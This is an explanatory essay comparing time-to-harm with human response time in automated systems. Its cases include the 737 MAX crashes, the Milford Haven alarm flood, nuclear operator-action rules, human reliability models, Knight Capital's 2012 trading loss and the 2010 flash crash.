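Aircraft designers have to assume a pilot response time, because the danger of a failure depends partly on what the pilots can do about it. For the 737 MAX, Boeing followed federal guidance and assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. MCAS was software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. A failed sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa in March 2019. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

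By 2012, Boeing had evidence against its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation during early development that year. The pilot concluded that the condition could be "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) quotes a November 2012 email in which one Boeing employee told another, "The reaction time was long."

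The assumed response time had to hold for nearly all pilots, and a professional test pilot took more than twice that long. One slow response is weak evidence about the average pilot, but it should at least have prompted more trials.

The time-to-harm was longer than the ten seconds. The Lion Air aircraft hit the sea about eleven minutes after take-off, and the Ethiopian one crashed after six. A late response let the aircraft pick up speed, which made the controls harder to move and recovery less likely, so the crash became unavoidable some time before the impact. On the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the motor that MCAS was using. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them. At Three Mile Island, too, the insight came from someone who had not been there at the start.

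In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined why the assumption had failed by comparing the pilots' behaviour with what Boeing's safety assessments had assumed. Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots coped with the nose-down movement, but had left out the other effects of a failed sensor. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall while other alerts indicated that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Aerospace America quotes the NTSB's finding that several alerts together can increase pilots' workload, and that this combination did not prompt the accident crews to carry out the correct procedure immediately.

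Boeing's simulator tests had therefore timed a much easier task than the one the crews faced. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, described a gap between the assumptions used in certification and what crews experienced when several alarms sounded at once, in remarks published by the Flight Safety Foundation. The NTSB also criticised the FAA for allowing manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear guidance on how to account for multiple alerts, and asked for better ways to check the assumptions.

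The regulator also took time to respond. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* draws on the House committee's work to describe what happened between the two crashes. Boeing and the FAA had determined that MCAS needed changes, but considered the risk too low to justify more than the directive the FAA had already sent to airlines. In January 2019 an FAA office began to review how the agency had certified MCAS. According to the committee, the office's draft concluded that Boeing had complied with every requirement, but implied that the assumptions about pilot reaction time were faulty. The FAA never finished the draft, which its managers were still reviewing when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, 132 days after the first accident.

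### Alarm floods

Engineers usually give each pump, tank and valve in a large plant its own alarm, with its own set point. This works for a small fault, but a large disturbance spreads through the connected equipment and trips many alarms in quick succession. Operators then receive the most messages when they have little time to read them. Engineers call this an *alarm flood*.

The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm that morning upset several parts of the refinery. During the disturbance, a valve at the outlet of one vessel stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. The operators kept pumping liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel for hours. The liquid eventually overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas, and broke one of the pipes. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped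 and exploded, roughly five hours after the trouble began.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or 25 a minute. If each alarm took one operator 30 seconds (an invented but generous figure), the two of them could clear four a minute. After 11 minutes they would have a backlog of about 230. By then, if they took the alarms in order, they would reach a new one almost an hour after it sounded.

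In practice, people in an alarm flood silence the alarms and stop reading them, and then they may miss the one that matters. After the accident, the British engineering body EEMUA issued guidance that classes more than 100 alarms in the ten minutes after an upset as definitely excessive and fewer than ten as manageable.

Besides the final 11 minutes, the operators had most of the previous five hours to find the problem. Hydrocarbons were flowing into a vessel and not coming out, so anyone who compared the two flows could have worked out that the outlet was shut. The investigators criticised the control-room displays for lacking an overview of the process, which would have made that comparison easy. The refinery's time-to-harm was long compared with that of cars or computer worms, but the crew still ran out of time because they never reached the right diagnosis. Warnings can also fail without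 a flood of alarms if they don't look like warnings, as with the automatic emails that staff at Knight Capital left unread.

### What training and displays can shorten

Better displays probably help most where diagnosis takes up most of the response time. A screen comparing the flow into and out of a vessel, or software that hides alarms that merely follow from an earlier one, might have saved the Milford Haven operators hours. Zhang and colleagues found that adding sound or vibration to a purely visual request cut drivers' takeover times by 1.41 seconds on average, although they had only a handful of studies to go on. They doubt that further new types of alert would achieve much, and favour training drivers to take over and keeping them from using handheld devices when an urgent request is possible.

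One second is a large share of a three-second takeover, but practice may not shorten takeovers as much on the road. The drivers in these experiments had their second takeover in the same session or the next, whereas a car owner may go years between emergencies.

For skills that fade, Bainbridge recommended that operators occasionally run the system by hand, or practise in a simulator if that isn't possible. A 2026 Financial Times column, which appeared in The Straits Times as *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, lists occasional manual flying among the lessons aviation has learnt from decades of automation. But Bainbridge also saw that nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of. Training can help pilots recognise known failures quickly, but it may do little to prepare them for failures that the designers didn't foresee.

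Reminders and instructions also have limits. On Volvo's test track, they controlled where drivers looked but did not ensure that drivers understood what they saw. People may change what they expect of a machine only after it fails, and reliable automation rarely fails.

Some of the delay cannot be removed, because moving an arm and stopping a car take time whatever the dashboard shows. Organisational delay seems easier to reduce, because a company can decide in advance who may stop a system and under what conditions, so that nobody has to wait for permission. Even a crew with that authority and perfect displays would need some seconds to read a warning and act on it, and in that time the number of machines infected by a worm like Slammer could double.

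## Measuring the margin

Before settling a design, engineers in several industries have to compare the time until harm with the time needed to respond. They use the comparison to decide whether they can leave a task to a person or have to automate it. They don't call the difference a margin, and they don't all start timing at the same moment.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | If the response doesn't fit |
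|---|---|---|---|
| Process safety time (refineries, chemical plants) | A failure in the process or its controls | The hazardous event | Start the shutdown earlier or fit faster equipment |
| Fault tolerant time interval (road vehicles) | A fault in the electronics | The earliest possible hazardous event | Detect and react faster, or limit what the fault can do |
| Available time (fires at US nuclear plants) | The cue for the operators to act | The adverse consequence | Add staff, refine the calculation or protect the equipment from fire |
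| 30-minute rule (UK nuclear plants) | The signal that a safety system is needed | The last moment at which starting the system still makes the plant safe | Automate the response |

Time to harm and reaction time are both shorter when counted from the alarm instead of the fault, but the margin between them is the same. Counting time to harm from the fault but reaction time from the alarm overstates the margin, because the reaction time then leaves out the delay between the fault and the alarm.

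### Process plants

Many refineries and chemical plants have automatic protection systems that close a valve or stop a pump. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, bases their required speed on *process safety time*. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines it as the time from a failure to the hazardous event if the safety function does not act.

Suppose a valve fails and the level in a vessel, normally 50%, rises by five percentage points a minute (invented figures). An alarm sounds at 70%, the automatic shutdown starts at 80%, and the vessel overflows at 100%. The process safety time, from the failure to the overflow, is ten minutes, but the shutdown system has only the last four. An operator who wants to fix the problem before the plant shuts down has two minutes from the alarm. The trade magazine PTQ (2025) separates these intervals because a shutdown system can use only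 the time left after the level reaches its set point.

*Interlock System Response Time*, on the engineering forum Instrumentation Tools, recommends that the shutdown finish within half its allocated time, since process safety time is itself uncertain. In the example, that means two minutes. If the valve takes three minutes to close, engineers can buy a faster valve or start the shutdown at 70%, which leaves six minutes. But if they start it at 70%, the plant will shut down for smaller disturbances, and the operator will have no time to prevent the shutdown.

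The response can also get slower over the years. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden gives the example of a valve on a pipe that gradually fouls, and advises designers to make sure the response is still fast enough at the end of the equipment's service period. The consultancy Kenexis says in its *Functional Safety Podcast* that the definition of process safety time is only partly helpful for specifying equipment, and it prefers to state a maximum response time directly.

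### Cars

The corresponding limit in a car can be too short for any driver to react. ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, calls this limit the *fault tolerant time interval* (FTTI). According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), the standard defines it as the minimum time between a fault and a possible hazardous event. *FTTI* (2024), a blog post, gives an example of 500 milliseconds for a car that accelerates by itself. Drivers take longer than that on average even to brake at a conspicuous stop sign, so the car's electronics have to catch this fault.

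Engineers divide the interval into time to detect the fault and time to react to it. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) points out that ISO 26262 requires them to divide it appropriately but gives very little guidance on how.

The end of the interval is harder to establish than the beginning. Engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but *Process Improvements* reports that they decide by subjective judgement when the hazardous event begins. *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) tries to calculate the interval for commercial trucks instead. The simplest calculation of this kind takes a car that accelerates by itself at a rate a. After time t it has gone further than the driver intended by d = ½at², so:

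t = √(2d/a)

At 2 m/s², the car takes half a second to go 25 centimetres too far and one second to go a metre too far (invented figures). Someone still has to decide the tolerable loss, which here is the acceptable distance for the car to go too far. Making that distance four times as large only doubles the time the car takes to cover it.

### Nuclear control rooms

Nuclear regulators have thought more than most about how much time people need. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says plants should be able to cope with a fault for about 30 minutes without operator action. If a fault needs a response sooner, an automatic system should provide it. Western European regulators use the same figure but count from the initiating event, whereas ONR counts from when the operators are told about it. The International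 Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

In an invented example of ONR's timeline, a fault occurs at minute 0 and the alarm sounds at minute 1. The crew would probably be ready to act by minute 19, but the designer is not allowed to count on any action before minute 31. If the action takes ten minutes, it counts as complete at minute 41. If the safety system has to start by minute 50, the margin is nine minutes. If it has to start by minute 35, the design fails the test, even though a real crew would probably have finished by minute 29.

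The 30-minute figure rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. ONR states that the figure doesn't come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would differ for every event and plant. Because early mistakes are more likely, operators should be able to start a safety system during the 30 minutes but not switch off one that is working correctly. At Three Mile Island, the crew cut back the emergency cooling water when the reactor needed it.

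ONR allows exceptions for simple cases. A crane driver who is already at the controls, gets a clear alarm and only has to stop the crane can reasonably respond in much less than 30 minutes. The owner of an existing plant that relies on operators acting sooner than that has to show that automation isn't reasonably practicable and that the operators have time to spare.

The American Nuclear Society wrote similar rules into a standard. ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) helped designers determine whether an operator could perform an action or an automatic system had to. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes the standard's rules as simple timing requirements with conservative margins, meant for early design. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also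 covers how to validate and track the times.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered a time criterion of its own. According to its *Item B-17*, the agency identified the issue in 1978 and closed it in 2000 with no new requirements, concluding that better training, emergency procedures and plant-by-plant risk studies had dealt with the concern. Its 1982 analysis assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful period just after an event and once in 1,000 later on, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. The analysts warned that a more detailed study could change their estimate of the criterion's value for money by a factor of ten to a hundred in either direction.

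### Testing a crew against a fire

If a fire threatens the equipment that keeps the reactor safe, some US plants rely on people to open valves or pull breakers by hand outside the control room. NRC staff compare the two durations for each of these actions. The agency's guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), defines an action as feasible if a crew can complete it in the available time, and as reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. One success in three attempts shows only that the action is feasible.

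The plant has to demonstrate each action at least once with a randomly chosen crew, although one demonstration may cover several similar actions. The crew has to fetch its tools from their usual places and wear breathing apparatus if a real fire would require it. If smoke could seriously reduce visibility, the plant generally can't count on the action.

Even a good demonstration leaves out the stuck valves, blocked routes and frightened people of a real fire. In 2004, a panel of six experts estimated how much time these would add. In one scenario, two workers had to protect a cooling system, and the panel assumed that a demonstration had taken 24 minutes. The experts' estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. In a harder version, where three valves had already closed by themselves, the assumed demonstration time was 32 minutes and the estimates ranged from 43 to 60. The panel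 eventually agreed that the available time should be at least twice the demonstrated time, partly to leave room for correcting mistakes. The NRC guide gives this factor of two as an example but doesn't require it.

A plant that can't show that its staff have enough time to respond may assign more people or replace an overly pessimistic calculation with a realistic one. Otherwise it has to protect the equipment with fire barriers, detectors and sprinklers, so that the equipment's safety no longer depends on how quickly someone gets there.

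### Time-reliability curves

Human reliability analysts, who estimate the probability of human error for risk studies, find the probability that a crew will be late by reading a time-reliability curve at the point where the available time runs out. A plant's owner can't get this probability from pass-or-fail tests.

One of the best-known curves comes from THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), a method in a 1983 handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the NRC. In its screening version, meant for a first rough analysis, the chance of a failed diagnosis is 50% 10 minutes after the alarm, 10% after 20 minutes, 1% after 30 minutes and 0.1% after an hour. These figures apply to any abnormal event, however easy or hard it is to recognise.

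The Human Cognitive Reliability method (HCR) adapts the curve to the task by using the time a typical crew needs. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* gives the formula for a later version, HCR/ORE:

P(no response in time) = 1 − Φ(ln(T/T_½)/σ)

T is the time available minus the time needed to carry out the action, and T_½ is the crew's median response time. The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the response times. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value. If T is 20 minutes, T_½ is 8 minutes and σ is 0.7, the chance that the crew doesn't respond in time is about 9.5%.

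The original HCR method had separate curves for routine skills, rule-following and working a problem out from knowledge. The Electric Power Research Institute tested the method with crews in plant simulators in the 1980s. The results did not support that division, and the later version replaced the three curves with the formula above.

Simulators can estimate the median and spread well, but they can't measure rare failures well. If 30 crews all respond in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10% (at 95% confidence). Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.1% would take about 3,000 successes in a row. The low end of any such curve is therefore mostly extrapolation. Simulator crews also know that something is about to happen.

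The curves also differ from one another. *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors* (Laumann and Rasmussen, 2014) cites a comparison by Reer and Sträter of curves from THERP, HCR and the French utility EDF. In all of them, the failure probability is 50% in the first minutes after an event, but how long it stays there varies. NRC staff have noted more generally that human reliability methods make different assumptions and often produce different results. The times used as inputs may also be rough. Choi, Kang and Jung (2024) estimated times for fires at a Korean plant by interviewing operators, and the NRC warns in its fire guide that operators can be optimistic about how fast they will act.

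### SPAR-H's multipliers

SPAR-H, another method developed for the NRC, uses a few categories instead of the curve. According to the reference page *SPAR-H*, the analyst starts with an error probability of 1% for a diagnosis or 0.1% for an action and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, training and available time. Laumann and Rasmussen list the time multipliers for diagnosis. The last column of the table shows each multiplier times the 1% starting value.

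| Time available for diagnosis | Multiplier | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Failure is certain | 100% |
| Barely adequate (two-thirds of the average time required) | 10 | 10% |
| Nominal (enough on average) | 1 | 1% |
| Extra (one to two times the nominal time, and over 30 minutes) | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Expansive (over twice the nominal time, and over 30 minutes) | 0.01 | 0.01% |

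SPAR-H is easy to use, and Boring and Blackman also call it reliable, but its figures for short times are hard to believe. Suppose response times follow the HCR/ORE formula with a σ of 0.7. If a crew gets two-thirds of the average time required, the chance of being late is 59% if "average" means the mean and 72% if it means the median. SPAR-H gives 10%. Analysts may avoid part of the problem by entering a generous estimate of the time required, but the result then depends on how generous each analyst's estimate is.

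Laumann and Rasmussen also think SPAR-H is too optimistic. Its multipliers follow THERP's screening table but leave out the table's 50% entry, so Laumann and Rasmussen propose a multiplier of 50 for extreme time pressure. They would also drop the 0.01 multiplier. They object that SPAR-H counts time pressure as a form of stress, although available time is a separate factor. In a study by Boring, analysts' ratings of stress and available time correlated at 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for actions, so analysts may be counting the same problem twice.

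### The probability of arriving too late

Time-reliability curves usually treat the time available as a fixed number, but time-to-harm also varies from one failure to the next. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Safety-related operator actions* proposed a computer model that predicts the distribution of times operators take to complete a task. Combining this with a distribution for time-to-harm would give the probability that people respond too late.

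Lognormal distributions are a convenient choice because durations can't be negative and occasionally run very long. Suppose T_h has median m_h and log standard deviation σ_h, and T_r has median m_r and log standard deviation σ_r. People are late when T_r > T_h, which is the same as ln T_r − ln T_h > 0. Both logarithms are normally distributed. If they are also independent, their difference is normal, with mean ln(m_r/m_h) and variance σ_h² + σ_r². Therefore:

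P(T_r > T_h) = Φ(ln(m_r/m_h) / √(σ_h² + σ_r²))

As an illustration, take a median time-to-harm of 20 minutes and a median response of 8 minutes, with log standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7. About two-thirds of failures then take between 12 and 33 minutes to do serious harm, and about two-thirds of responses take between 4 and 16 minutes. The chance of arriving too late is:

Φ(ln(8/20) / √(0.25 + 0.49)) = Φ(−1.065) ≈ 14%

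People typically have two and a half times as long as they need to respond, but they are still late about one time in seven. Comparing only the medians would give a margin of +12 minutes and wouldn't show how often people are late.

Halving the median response to 4 minutes cuts the chance of being late to about 3%. Doubling the median time-to-harm has the same effect, because the formula uses only the ratio of the two medians. Making responses more consistent, so that σ_r falls from 0.7 to 0.35, cuts the chance to about 7% even if the median response is no faster. To reduce the chance of being late to 1% without reducing either spread, the median time-to-harm would have to be 7.4 times the median response, or almost an hour.

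The NRC panel's factor of two now looks like a smaller margin. If σ_r is 0.7 and the available time is fixed at twice the median response time, a crew would be late 16% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would require a σ_r of about 0.3 or less. The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, which expected plants to use a deliberately pessimistic available time, but it shows that a safety factor means little without some idea of how much response times vary.

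### How far to trust the number

The 14% assumes that the inputs are right. Serious failures are rare, so there are usually few real cases from which to estimate the inputs. If the 0.7 for σ_r came from only five responses, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4 to 2.0. The chance of being late could then be from 8% to 33%, even if every other input were right.

A lognormal distribution also implies that everyone responds eventually. If 5% of operators never respond, perhaps because they are asleep or have switched off the alarm, the 14% becomes about 19%, and allowing more time cannot reduce it below 5%.

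When the two durations are far apart, a rough guess at each is enough to decide whether a person can be relied on. If people typically have a hundred times as long as they need, they will be late only about 1% of the time, even with a combined log standard deviation of 2, more than twice the value in the example. If the ratio is reversed, they will be late about 99% of the time. The calculation is least certain when the durations are within a factor of ten or so of each other.

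The formula also assumes that the two durations are independent, which they probably aren't. A failure that spreads quickly may set off more alarms and confuse people, so that they respond most slowly when they have the least time. With a correlation of ρ between the logarithms, the variance becomes σ_h² + σ_r² − 2ρσ_hσ_r. A ρ of −0.5 raises the chance of being late from 14% to 19%. But people also hurry when they can see that time is short, as drivers do when a car gives them less time to take over. A ρ of +0.5 lowers the chance to 7%. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people understand what is happening. Drivers can see the road ahead, but the operators at Milford Haven couldn't see that the vessel was filling.

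A system also has a different margin for each way it can fail. In an invented example, a plant has a slow fault every month, which operators handle too late once in 1,000 times, and a fast fault every ten years, which they handle too late nine times out of ten. Overall, they are late in fewer than 1% of failures, but the fast fault accounts for almost 90% of the late responses. The calculation is useful only if analysts do it separately for each type of failure and weigh each by how often it happens and how much damage it does.

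Measuring the margin requires a list of possible failures, and some will be missing from it. Boeing's simulator tests left out the other alerts that a failed sensor sets off, so more runs would have made the results more precise without showing how pilots respond when those alerts are present. ONR advises considerable caution about claims for early operator action in severe accidents, because operators have met such accidents only in exercises and in simulators with limited models. An analyst can add an allowance for unforeseen failures but has to guess its size. If one failure in ten is unforeseen and people respond too late to half of those, they will be late in at least 5% of all failures, however good the figures for the known failures are.

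## Automated trading

Trading firms and exchanges time-stamp almost everything their systems do and measure the damage in dollars. This makes it easier to reconstruct how fast the harm happened and how fast people responded than it is for most automated systems, though usually only after the losses have occurred.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because one of its servers was running old code. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

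The fault was in a router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller orders and sends them to the exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter tracked the shares Power Peg had traded so that it would stop once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

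In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the New York Stock Exchange to launch a programme for small investors' orders. Its programmers reused a flag that used to switch on Power Peg. Technicians copied the new code onto the router's servers over several days, but one technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require a second person to check the work.

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for completed orders no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

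Knight had warnings well before the faulty trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., some orders for pre-market trading reached the router, and an internal system sent emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, its staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them. Anyone who understood the first email would have had 89 minutes to find the missed server before the market opened.

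Senior employees watching the firm's position monitor saw a large position building up in account 33 almost as soon as trading began. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account held leftover trades from several sources. The monitor also lagged when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong. It didn't display the account's limit, so only someone who remembered the limit could see that the position had passed it.

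The technical staff then looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had the old Power Peg code, so new customer orders now triggered the fault there too. If orders were spread evenly over the eight servers, new orders would have gone wrong at eight times the previous rate.

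Knight could have stopped the router without diagnosing the fault, since anyone could see that the firm was buying shares nobody had asked for. But the router carried about 1% of all US share trading, so disconnecting it was a big step. Knight's technical staff had no guidance on when to do this, and the SEC concluded that they had needed it. After the orders stopped, the firm still held the unwanted positions and had to get rid of them to find out how much the morning's trading had cost.

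### What a limit or a faster decision would have saved

The unwanted positions add up to about $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second if spread evenly over 2,700 seconds. Knight had set a $2 million position limit on the 33 account, but no automated control enforced it. At that rate, such a control would have triggered in about a second.

The actual rate varied with when customer orders arrived and which servers were faulty at the time. If positions had at first built up at a tenth of the average rate, the limit would have tripped after about eight seconds, still faster than a person watching a slow monitor could have reacted.

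A position limit differs from a tolerable loss. Knight lost about seven cents per dollar of unwanted position, so $2 million of positions would have cost it roughly $140,000. Its losses averaged $170,000 a second. At that rate, it would have reached a tolerable loss of $50 million (an invented figure) in just under five minutes, which is the time-to-harm. The response latency was about 45 minutes, so the margin was about minus 40 minutes.

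Five minutes can be enough time for a person to stop a system if they have the authority to disconnect it. If Knight's staff had taken one minute to notice the position, two to ask whether anyone could explain it, and one to disconnect the router, the firm would have lost about $41 million at the average rate, less than a tenth of its actual loss. Staff could not have acted fast enough to enforce the $2 million limit, but they could have prevented most of the loss by stopping the system before trying to find out what was wrong.

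A cap on order size would not have stopped any of Knight's trades, which averaged about 100 shares. The firm had a price control that kept orders within 9.5% of the best available price, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, as the 212 orders were. A price control also can't stop a program from losing a great deal of money at normal prices.

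The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. This check seems to fit the fault best, because the router made an average of about 19,000 trades for each affected customer order. A comparison would have revealed the excess within moments, without anyone having to guess the right dollar limit.

Knight had a similar problem in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not review the others. Some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down automatically when they reached a limit on profit and loss, but the router had no such protection.

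### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's loss came from one faulty program, but in the flash crash two years earlier, programs that mostly worked as their owners intended drove prices down together. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 900 points in less than five minutes and regained most of that in the next 15 minutes (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012, *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*).

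Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash. Their joint findings are dated 30 September 2010, almost five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the findings at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

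News of the European debt crisis had already made investors nervous that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the trader could have managed the sale by hand. A person would probably have slowed down when the price dropped.

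The program treated high trading volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, which is reasonable on most days. But high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing contracts among themselves, which the investigators called a "hot potato" effect. This raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and the program sold faster in response.

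A simple model, which isn't the investigators' own, shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose other people trade V contracts a minute, the program sells S a minute, and fast traders pass on each of the program's contracts h more times within the minute. The program's sales in the next minute are then:

S_next = 0.09 × (V + (1 + h)S)

If this settles at a steady rate, that rate is:

S = 0.09V / (1 − 0.09(1 + h))

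If nobody resells the contracts, the program sells about 10% of V. If each contract is traded five more times, the program sells about 20% of V, and with nine more trades it sells 90%. Above about ten, sales have no steady rate and grow every minute until something else stops them. A limit on the price or on the number of contracts sold per minute would have broken the feedback loop.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and fewer than 1,050 buy orders remained in the E-mini market, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the firms acting as go-betweens together never held more than about 6,000 contracts over the four days studied, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. They also found that the high-frequency traders among these firms kept to their usual pattern of trading as prices fell. That pattern depended on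 finding someone to sell to within seconds.

At that point the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. This automatic protection, called Stop Logic, triggered when a chain of waiting orders was about to push the price outside a set range, in this case six index points. During the pause traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place, and the market reopened with an auction. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the price reopened slightly higher and rose by more than 40 points, or about 4%, in the next three minutes.

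Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out why a market is collapsing. The investigators took months, and some of their account is still in dispute. The 2022 article *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* describes a similar difficulty with a sudden price swing in US government bonds in October 2014, for which an official report found no single clear cause. The pause worked even though nobody knew the cause, because it only had to give buyers, or their programs, enough time to place orders.

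It is harder to say how much the pause contributed to the rebound. A pause triggered by an extreme price will often come before a rebound, whether or not it helps. But FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program continued past the low point, until 2:51. If it had sold all 75,000 contracts by then, it sold about 7,300 a minute after the pause, compared with about 2,600 a minute before it, yet the price rose. So the speed of the selling can't fully explain the crash. The number of willing buyers mattered at least as much, and the pause gave them time to come back.

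Nanex, a market data firm, rejected the official explanation. It blamed delayed price feeds and a flood of quotes, and argued that the fund's program sold most of its contracts after prices hit bottom. The official figures are consistent with the claim about timing, since about 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2:45:28, but selling the first 35,000 could still have contributed to the fall in prices.

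The pause covered only the E-mini, so the prices of many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from ordinary investors who had left instructions to sell if a share fell below a certain price. By about 3:08 most prices had recovered. Exchanges later reversed part of the harm by cancelling some of the worst trades, but investors who had sold at bad but less extreme prices had no such remedy.

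In the 2010 flash crash, the fund's selling program ran for 13 minutes before the low point, and someone at the fund who was watching the price could have stopped it at any time. Drum (2010) wrote in Mother Jones that such things were no longer "happening at human speeds", which was true of the last few seconds. The person best placed to respond may not have been watching, or may not have seen a falling price as a fault in a program that was running as designed.

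### Price jumps shorter than a second

Some price movements end before anyone could notice them. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for these in US share prices in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), and published a revised version in 2013. They defined a crash as a fall of more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds, in which the share's price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up. A spike was an equivalent rise.

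*Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami press release, reports 18,520 crashes and spikes from January 2006 to February 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market. Shorter events were much more common than longer ones. Those lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) outnumbered those lasting 900 to 1,000 milliseconds by about ten to one.

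The researchers mainly argue that the market behaves differently below human response times. For events longer than about a second, the sizes of the price changes fitted a power law, meaning that doubling the size of a change always made it rarer by the same factor. The fit broke down as they included shorter and shorter events, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. They interpret the change as a transition from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

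Their explanation is crowding. A program that has to act in milliseconds must be simple, so it can use only a little of the recent price history. In their model, each of N traders looks at the last m price movements, and there are 2^(m+1) substantially different strategies for responding to them. If there are fewer strategies than traders, many traders use the same one and buy or sell together. The typical price swing then grows in proportion to N, rather than to the square root of N as in a more varied market.

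For example, 1,000 traders who look at the last three movements have only 16 strategies to share, and the model's formulas give a typical swing of 144 to 204 units. If the same traders looked at the last 13 movements, they would have 16,384 strategies and a typical swing of about 31 units. Crowding therefore makes the swings roughly five to seven times larger.

The crowding mechanism is plausible, but the link to human reaction times is weaker. The 650 milliseconds is only the time the grandmaster needs to notice the danger, and the researchers' own figure for noticing and reacting is usually about a second. Few traders could place an order by hand even in that time, so it's unclear why people's influence on prices should disappear at exactly that point. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations may fit, and that choosing between them might require data on who made each trade.

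Golub and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation, that American order-routing rules allow these crashes. US shares trade on many exchanges at once. The rules generally prevent an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, but they don't protect the next-best price. A trader can use an *intermarket sweep order* to take the best-priced shares on every exchange while sending a large order to just one. The large order is then filled at worse and worse prices on that exchange, even if others still have shares at better prices.

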